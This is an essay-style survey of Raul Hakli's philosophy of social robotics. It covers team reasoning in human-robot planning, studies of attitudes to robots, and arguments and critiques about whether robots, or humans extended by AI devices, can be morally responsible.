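A robot that has just joined a team has no such history, so it has to rely more on reasoning. In *Cooperative Human–Robot Planning with Team Reasoning*, Hakli (2017) proposed a way for it to do so. In his main example, a human and a robot are building a tower of bricks with a pyramid on top. Both can reach the first brick, but each would rather save effort. The table gives the payoffs each would assign privately and those they use once they have agreed on what is best for the team.

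| Human | Robot | Private payoffs (human, robot) | Team payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes brick | waits | 1, 4 | 4 |
| waits | takes brick | 4, 1 | 3 |
| waits | waits | 2, 2 | 2 |
| takes brick | takes brick | 0, 0 | 0 |

With the private payoffs, waiting is better for both the human and the robot whatever the other does, so both wait and no tower is built. With the team payoffs, they face the same difficulty as in Hi-Lo, because the first two rows are both equilibria. A robot that only looks for best replies concludes that it should take the brick if the human waits and wait if the human takes it. Team reasoning selects the first row, in which the human, who is nearer, takes the brick.

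The team payoffs matter here because if the private payoffs were simply added up, the first two rows would tie at 5 and team reasoning could not choose between them. The human is nearer, which breaks the tie. Hakli recognises that constructing a team's payoffs is difficult, and he assumes for the paper that someone has done it. The designer might supply them or the partners might agree on them, and he suggests that later versions of the robot could learn them from experience.

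For longer tasks, the robot needs a set of possible joint plans and a function for scoring them. The function might measure time, materials or the chance of success. In a robot that assists elderly people, comfort and easily understood movements would matter more than speed. If the robot reasons explicitly about mental states, it must also represent what "we" intend, as well as its own intentions and the human's. The robot finds the joint plan with the highest score, works out its own part and begins, while observing its partner. When the human departs from the plan, the robot looks for the best plan compatible with what both have done so far.

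The same procedure can lead the robot to help. If the human is taking longer than expected to place a block, a plan in which the robot steadies the tower may now score higher than one in which it waits. If two plans tie, either partner can break the tie by starting on one, for example by reaching for the pyramid. Hakli also considers teams of humans and robots searching for a missing person. In an existing method, the robots let the humans choose one way round an obstacle and then take the other themselves. He suggests that the robots could sometimes go first, since they may calculate the best joint plan faster and people are better at recognising what others intend.

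This differs from what roboticists call human-aware planning, in which a robot plans its own actions around predictions of what people will do. Hakli classed the methods of the time as I-mode planning because they included no plan for the team. Later researchers in that field have also worked on shared tasks. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning*, present an approach in which a human and a robot have a common objective, but the robot still emulates the human's decisions and reactions because it cannot direct a person as it could another machine.

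Hakli's robot cannot direct its partner either, so his method depends on what the partner is like. She has to share the goal, set her private aims aside, rank the plans roughly as the robot does, and understand what it is doing. Hakli does not propose training people for this, because he assumes they already make decisions in roughly this way. But a person who enjoys placing bricks may take one nearer to the robot. The robot can adjust its scoring to fit her habits, though it is then mostly predicting her, much as human-aware planners do. Hakli expected his method to reduce the need for communication and make robots more predictable. He called it "merely a sketch" that still needed implementing and evaluating.

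### What a social robot needs

In 2020 Hakli, the philosopher Víctor Fernández Castro and the roboticist Aurélie Clodic listed minimal requirements for social agency. In their abstract on PhilPeople, they present the list as a guideline for social robotics. It covers the capacities and skills that go with being social, but does not specify what processes inside the machine should produce them.

They based it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. A chess player does this when expecting a computer to protect its queen, without having to decide whether the computer really wants anything. The three authors extended this to a social stance. An example in Hakli's planning paper suggests why beliefs and goals might not be enough. In a supermarket, people can predict that customers will take their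 shopping to the till and that the cashier will ask for money because they know what people in these roles do, without working out what anyone believes.

Such a list is useful to engineers because they can check it against behaviour. It also sets a lower standard than Hakli and Mäkelä had set for groups. They had praised Tuomela for grounding a group's attitudes in the minds of its members rather than in the interpretations of outsiders, but a robot has no members. The lower standard may be enough for designing a helpful machine, but whether anyone can blame a robot for what it does is a separate question.

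Hakli also did empirical research with the group in Aarhus on how people regard robots. In a 2015 pilot study, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, he, Malene Damholdt and five other colleagues studied the attitudes of 14 elderly residents of a rehabilitation centre to a robot that a person controlled remotely. The researchers examined whether changes in the residents' attitudes were related to their personalities, how often they met the robot, and what they were told about how it worked.

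Fourteen people, all from a single centre, are a very small sample for studying three factors, and one or two unusual residents could change the result. The choice of robot also limits what the study can show about machines like Hakli's tower-builder, because residents who know there is an operator may be responding partly to that person.

The group also developed a questionnaire, the ASOR, to measure attitudes towards social robots, and presented an earlier version at the 2016 Robophilosophy conference. A team from several disciplines wrote the 37 items in the 2020 paper's version, starting from a theory of how social robots might affect five aspects of relatedness, the ways in which people relate to others. The theory gives the questionnaire more structure than a general question about whether people like robots, but the public may not divide the subject the same way. People's answers may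 also differ from how they behave when a robot hands them a brick, and Hakli's planning method depends on their behaviour.

### Conferences, books and solidarity

Hakli also edited the proceedings of the 2014 Robophilosophy conference in Aarhus, *Sociable Robots and the Future of Social Relations*, with Seibt and Marco Nørskov. With Mäkelä and Seibt, he edited the proceedings of the August 2022 conference in Helsinki, listed in dblp as *Social Robots in Social Institutions*. Hakli had long studied institutions in his other work. In Helsinki, he, Clodic and two other colleagues also presented the roboticists' side of the theme, asking how to design robots for complex social environments.

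Between the two conferences, in 2017, Hakli and Seibt published *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*, a collection of eleven philosophical studies. They write on PhilPeople that social robots challenge the traditional idea of social interaction, which presupposes that participants are conscious, have intentions and understand norms. They leave open whether relations with robots can be social, and whether robots can have obligations or make claims on people. They also ask how living with robots will change relations among humans. On this view, robophilosophy studies machines and also re-examines concepts that philosophers had developed with only humans in mind.

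Hakli has also continued to work on social ontology that doesn't involve robots. In 2020 he, Tuomela and Mäkelä edited *Social Ontology in the Making*, a collection of papers from three decades that includes the 2010 article on we-reasoning. In "Solidarity and We-reasoning" (2023) he used the same approach to ask what distinguishes solidarity from altruism and from acting on moral principle. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he examines the premises a person needs to be motivated by solidarity and argues that some must be about "us".

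A nurse might join a strike because she wants to help her badly paid colleagues, or because she thinks justice requires it. On Hakli's account, she acts out of solidarity only if she reasons from something like "We are demanding better pay". That reasoning fits a nurse better than a student who joins the picket line but will never work in a hospital. To act out of solidarity, the student would need to see herself and the nurses as a "we" of some kind, perhaps as people who all have to work for a living.

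## Can robots, or humans joined with machines, be morally responsible?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argued that robots are not fit to be held responsible, meaning that they lack something an agent needs if others are to praise or blame it fairly for its own actions. If the robot in Hakli's planning paper dropped a brick on its partner's foot, she could blame the company that built it, or herself for standing too close, but on their view she could not fairly blame the robot. Their argument is unusual because it allows robots every ability that a moral agent could need.

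### Mäkelä's argument about groups

The two started from an argument Mäkelä published in 2007 about companies and other group agents. Philosophers who hold companies responsible often point out that a group's views can differ from those of its members, as when the panel in the discursive dilemma votes against closing a bridge that it has just declared old and damaged. The group then seems to have a mind of its own. Mäkelä replied that the members design it to work this way. They set up the group for their own purpose, which becomes the core of its values. They also choose its decision procedure, which is the only means by which the group can reflect on those values.

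The members also control what the group does. A company can sign a contract only if somebody signs it, and that person knows what she is doing and can respond to reasons against signing. Mäkelä concluded that group agents depend so heavily on their members that it would be unfair to hold the groups responsible in their own right.

Only half of this applies to robots. Engineers give a robot its goals, much as founders give a company its purpose, but at some point the robot becomes able to act without continuous human control. Roboticists call such a machine autonomous, but philosophers use the word more strictly, for agents that govern themselves, including their own values and goals. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore needed an argument that robots lack autonomy in the philosophical sense even when nobody is controlling them.

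### Ann, Beth and the reward function

Most arguments against responsible robots are based on a single ability that morality requires and robots lack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for instance, argued that robots cannot suffer, which makes it hard to see how anyone could punish them. Roboticists tend to reply that they can build the missing ability into future robots. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this dispute by granting the robot all such abilities from the start. They imagine one that is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values, and adopts those it finds the best reasons for.

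They then turn to the philosopher Alfred Mele's history-sensitive account of autonomy, on which an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it came to have its values. In Mele's example, Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, every day. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of careful reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann and, when he fails to persuade her, secretly hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now loves working all day and, like Ann, approves of her life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, even though the two women now have the same psychology in every relevant respect, which would mean that the difference lies in their pasts.

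Mele describes what happened to Beth using pro-attitudes, the values, desires, preferences and goals that move an agent to act. A pro-attitude is unsheddable, in practice, if the agent's own psychology stops her from doing anything that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. If she did not arrange this herself, the pro-attitude is not authentically hers. Mele extends the idea to an agent who never had other values by imagining a devil who creates someone with unsheddable values already in place. A robot is more like this creature than like Beth, because its designers have no earlier values to erase.

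With these pieces, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a robot has every capacity that moral agency requires.
2. An agent is responsible for an action only if the pro-attitudes behind it are authentically its own.
3. A pro-attitude is not authentically an agent's own if the agent cannot shed it and did not arrange this itself.
4. Designers have to give a robot some goal to begin with, such as a reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour as it learns. Without one, it would have no motivation to do anything, even to learn.
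5. This goal is a pro-attitude, and the robot cannot shed it.
6. So the robot's history undermines its responsibility for whatever it does because of that goal.

Being able to learn does not make a robot morally responsible. A delivery robot may surprise its designers by finding a short cut through people's gardens, but it takes the short cut because that raises a score somebody else defined.

The fifth step needs more support than it gets. To show what shedding one's values looks like, Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine this happening to a robot. But they have already granted the robot the ability to examine its values and adopt better ones. If it can do this with all its goals,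 it can shed its reward function. Otherwise, it lacks an ability that the soldier's son has, which roboticists can again promise to add to the next model.

There is also the technical difficulty that engineers often use a reward function only during training, and the finished robot runs without it. The robot's goals are then whatever tendencies it acquired in training, and showing that it cannot shed them would take a further argument.

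In 2016, Hakli and Mäkelä claimed only that the right capacities "may not be enough" and presented their argument as an explanation of why most people doubt that robots are moral agents. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they made the stronger claim that robots, as products of engineering, *cannot* have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires.

### Genes, upbringing and designers

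People do not choose their genes or their upbringing either, so an argument that robots are not responsible might apply to everyone. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that being shaped by outside causes does not in itself destroy autonomy, because it depends on the kind of shaping. The soldier's son, for example, got his values from his father but was able to give them up.

This separates the robot from the soldier's son, but perhaps not from people in general. Many parents could not stop caring about their children however hard they tried, and hardly anyone can get rid of the desire to avoid pain. Nobody arranged to have these attitudes. Hakli and Mäkelä concede, following Mele, that the source of compulsion need not be an agent, although earlier in the same paper they say that robots cannot be responsible because "other agents" designed them. Given that concession, they cannot exempt people on the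 grounds that our attitudes came from evolution, which is not an agent. If evolution can compel, then a mother who lies to the police to protect her son acts on a compelled pro-attitude, and the argument undermines her responsibility too.

The best answer is probably that people have many pro-attitudes and can weigh one against another. The mother also values honesty, and could have acted on that. But then people and robots differ in degree, and an engineer could build a robot with many goals, most of which it can revise. Such a robot would be as much a product of engineering as any other, yet the case against its responsibility would be much weaker.

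Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, criticises the reply on different grounds. He quotes its 2019 version, which adds that an agent can be autonomous even in a deterministic universe if its choices come from its own authentic goals and values. This answers philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility, but not Harry Frankfurt or John Martin Fischer, who think that responsibility is compatible with determinism and that a designed agent can be responsible.

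Gudmunsen points out that Mele's own later work raises a problem for the 2016 argument. In one of Mele's stories, Diana assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Mele suggests that philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism should regard Ernie as free and responsible, since in a deterministic universe his origin does not differ significantly from anyone else's. A defender of the 2016 argument can fairly reply that Ernie, unlike a robot, may be able to shed his values, but this means that having a designer is not what disqualifies the robot.

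Gudmunsen proposes a different historical condition, under which an agent lacks autonomy over an action if the action's "causal source" is something another agent did. The causal source is, roughly, the earlier factor on which the action depends most strongly and reliably. This condition separates Beth and most robots from ordinary people, but it relies on the role of other agents, which Hakli and Mäkelä had called inessential. It also doesn't exclude every robot. If engineers let an evolutionary process determine how a robot behaves, no designer's action would be the causal source of what the robot did. *Designing responsible agents*, a 2025 article in Ethics and Information Technology, is more optimistic still, defending the view that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, although the difficulty of building one depends on the theory.

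### Opposing views of groups and machines

The philosopher Christian List, who developed an influential theory of group agency with Pettit, also compares groups with machines but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the information it needs to assess its choices, and has control over them. He thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions, since they have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back. He sees no obstacle in principle to a machine meeting the conditions too, though he thought in 2021 that existing systems fell short.

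List compares designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison supports his claim that a machine's actions are not simply its designer's. It gives weaker support to the idea that the machine is responsible, because adults can reject what their parents taught them. List also mentions systems that might evolve in an artificial environment without a designer. Here the concession about compulsion helps Hakli and Mäkelä, since an evolved robot with a goal it cannot give up is compelled whether or not anybody chose it. But they cannot use the concession against evolved robots without facing the problem of the mother and her son.

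The deeper disagreement is about Beth. List's conditions concern what an agent is like when it acts, and Beth seems to meet them all after the brainwashing. She can tell right from wrong, knows what she is doing and decides her own working hours. List mentions brainwashing as a case in which the victim lacks information, but Beth may have all the information relevant to her choices. Anyone who thinks it unfair to blame her for neglecting her friends will want a condition about her past, as Mele does.

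Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, agrees with much of the case against robots being morally responsible. He compares design to covert manipulation, in which one person controls another by planting beliefs and desires in her. He also rejects two common replies. A random element in a machine's choices does not make them its own, he argues, because its designers put the randomness there. Letting the machine rewrite its own code does not make them its own either, because its original design sets the standards for choosing which changes to make.

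On groups, though, Courtenage disagrees with Mäkelä, who excuses a group because it depends on its members. Courtenage holds the group responsible for that same reason. A company's board members have wills that its founders did not design, and they can bring in new values, for example by adopting an environmental policy. The founders' influence is therefore partial, and Courtenage thinks that only total manipulation excuses an agent.

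This leads him to make an exception for some future machines. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to make humans happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how to do this from the people around it. Its design might constrain it so little that it is free enough to be responsible, though he admits that he cannot say where the threshold lies. The suggestion still challenges the 2016 argument, which holds that a single goal an agent cannot give up is enough to undermine responsibility for everything that follows from it. Most people cannot give up the wish to be happy, and nobody excuses their actions for that reason.

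Dane Leigh Gogoshin, a member of Hakli and Mäkelä's research group, questions how much responsibility practices demand. Gogoshin argues that when people praise and blame each other, they track the ability to comply with moral norms more than the reasons behind an action. In so far as these practices regulate behaviour, they work largely by conditioning. Robots that reliably follow moral rules could then belong to the moral community at this behavioural level, wherever their goals came from. One can accept this and still deny that a robot ever *deserves* blame. The woman with the injured foot might scold the robot because scolding improves its aim, even if the robot has not wronged her.

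### Sharing responsibility with a machine

If robots are never responsible, there may be harms for which nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Hakli and Mäkelä explain that philosophers since Aristotle have tied responsibility to control and knowledge, and that a program that learns can deprive people of both. It often surprises its programmers, and its owners and users may understand it even less. Considering all these people as a group does not help if none of them has the missing knowledge.

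Some philosophers would fill the gap with a hybrid agent, which they regard as a single agent made up of humans and machines. If a radiologist and a diagnostic program together miss a tumour, on this view the pair is responsible, and the program bears part of the responsibility even though it could not bear all of it alone. Hakli and Mäkelä argue against this that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either, because only a moral agent can bear any blame at all. Working with a radiologist does not change how the program got its goals. Treating the pair as a group agent does not help either, if Mäkelä was right that groups are not responsible in their own right.

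This work builds on their 2018 paper "Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing", which examines three forms of argument for sharing responsibility with machines. The two consider all three invalid, meaning that the conclusion could be false even if the premises were true.

The argument from gradual properties holds that because abilities such as self-control come in degrees, a machine that has some of them should have some responsibility. But responsibility may begin only at a threshold, just as a medical student who has passed a third of her exams is not allowed to perform a third of an operation.

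According to the argument from responsibility gaps, if the people involved are not responsible enough to account for the harm, the machine must be responsible for the rest. List, who thinks machines could be responsible, also rejects this inference. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which few people are to blame, but this does not make the hurricane responsible. He argues instead from what machines might be able to do.

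The argument from extended agency begins with a person and a device that act as a single agent. If that agent is responsible, the device seems to share the responsibility, but parts do not always share the properties of the whole. For example, a burglar's fingers are not responsible for opening a safe, even though the burglar is.

The argument from gradual properties becomes valid if we add the premise that responsibility has no threshold and grows steadily with self-control. But that premise would need defending, which is harder than pointing out that machines have some self-control.

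### People with AI-extenders

The example of the burglar's fingers raises the question of what counts as part of an agent. Hakli and Mäkelä took up this question with two other members of RADAR in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared online in April 2025 and in a journal issue in 2026. They discuss AI-extenders, devices so tightly coupled with a person that they perform part of that person's thinking. One example is the navigation app of a taxi driver who finds her way expertly with it and would be lost without it.

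An extender, unlike the robots in the earlier papers, is not autonomous even in the engineering sense, so the driver and her app do not collaborate. Telakivi and colleagues adopt the notation A+E for a collective of two agents and A[E] for one agent, A, extended by a device, E. Only the collective includes a second agent that might share the responsibility.

They ask whether adding a device can change a person's status as a moral agent. For this they use three conditions, adapted from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. A moral agent is

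1. able to choose freely,
2. able to weigh moral reasons when working out what it should do, and
3. both willing and able to do what it has concluded it should.

Riku, one of their hypothetical users, cannot read other people's emotions. He wants to take people's feelings into account, but he often fails to notice that he has upset someone, so he cannot deliberate about what to do next. In such situations, he does not meet the second condition. He then gets a smart helmet that detects emotions from faces, movements and tone of voice. Once he has learned to use this information in his deliberations, he meets the condition and becomes responsible for how he treats people in these situations.

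Reko starts out as a full moral agent with a busy life. He installs an assistant that plans his day, drafts his messages and sometimes advises him to drop a task. After a while the device is in effect making his decisions, and he no longer meets the first condition. It may still be fair to blame him if he chose the device knowing the risks. He could also find it difficult to give up, because such devices may be addictive and the abilities they replace may deteriorate.

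Telakivi and colleagues note that they count Riku's helmet as part of the agent but describe Reko as an agent held back by an external device. They defend this difference by distinguishing two levels of description. Riku with the helmet and Reko with the device may be alike as systems that process information. But they hold that a moral agent is whatever has the three capacities, so a device belongs to the agent if it helps provide those capacities but not if it blocks them.

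This is a reasonable way to draw the line if the purpose is to decide whom to hold responsible. It has an odd consequence for devices that both enable and steer their users. If Riku's helmet also began to nudge him towards certain people, it would be partly inside him and partly outside. The authors accept that one extender can do both at once, and they recommend judging case by case.

The new paper mostly fits the 2019 view. Riku's helmet makes him responsible but is not itself responsible for anything, so no machine shares the responsibility. The paper fits less well with the earlier work on engineered capacities. Hakli and Mäkelä wrote in 2016 that a robot lacks responsibility precisely because someone engineered the capacity that responsibility requires, and engineers also made Riku's new capacity. He can answer that he got the helmet to serve a wish he already had, and Mele makes an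 exception for what an agent arranges for herself.

Another of the paper's characters, Mari, cannot give this answer. Her borderline personality disorder is so severe that she cannot make free choices without a shirt that helps her control her impulses. She could not have freely chosen the shirt, yet Telakivi and colleagues count her as a moral agent when she wears it. Agreeing with them means giving up the broad claim that engineered capacities undermine responsibility and keeping only the narrower claim about goals that an agent cannot shed. The narrower claim does not apply to Mari, because the shirt gives her more control over her actions but no new goal.
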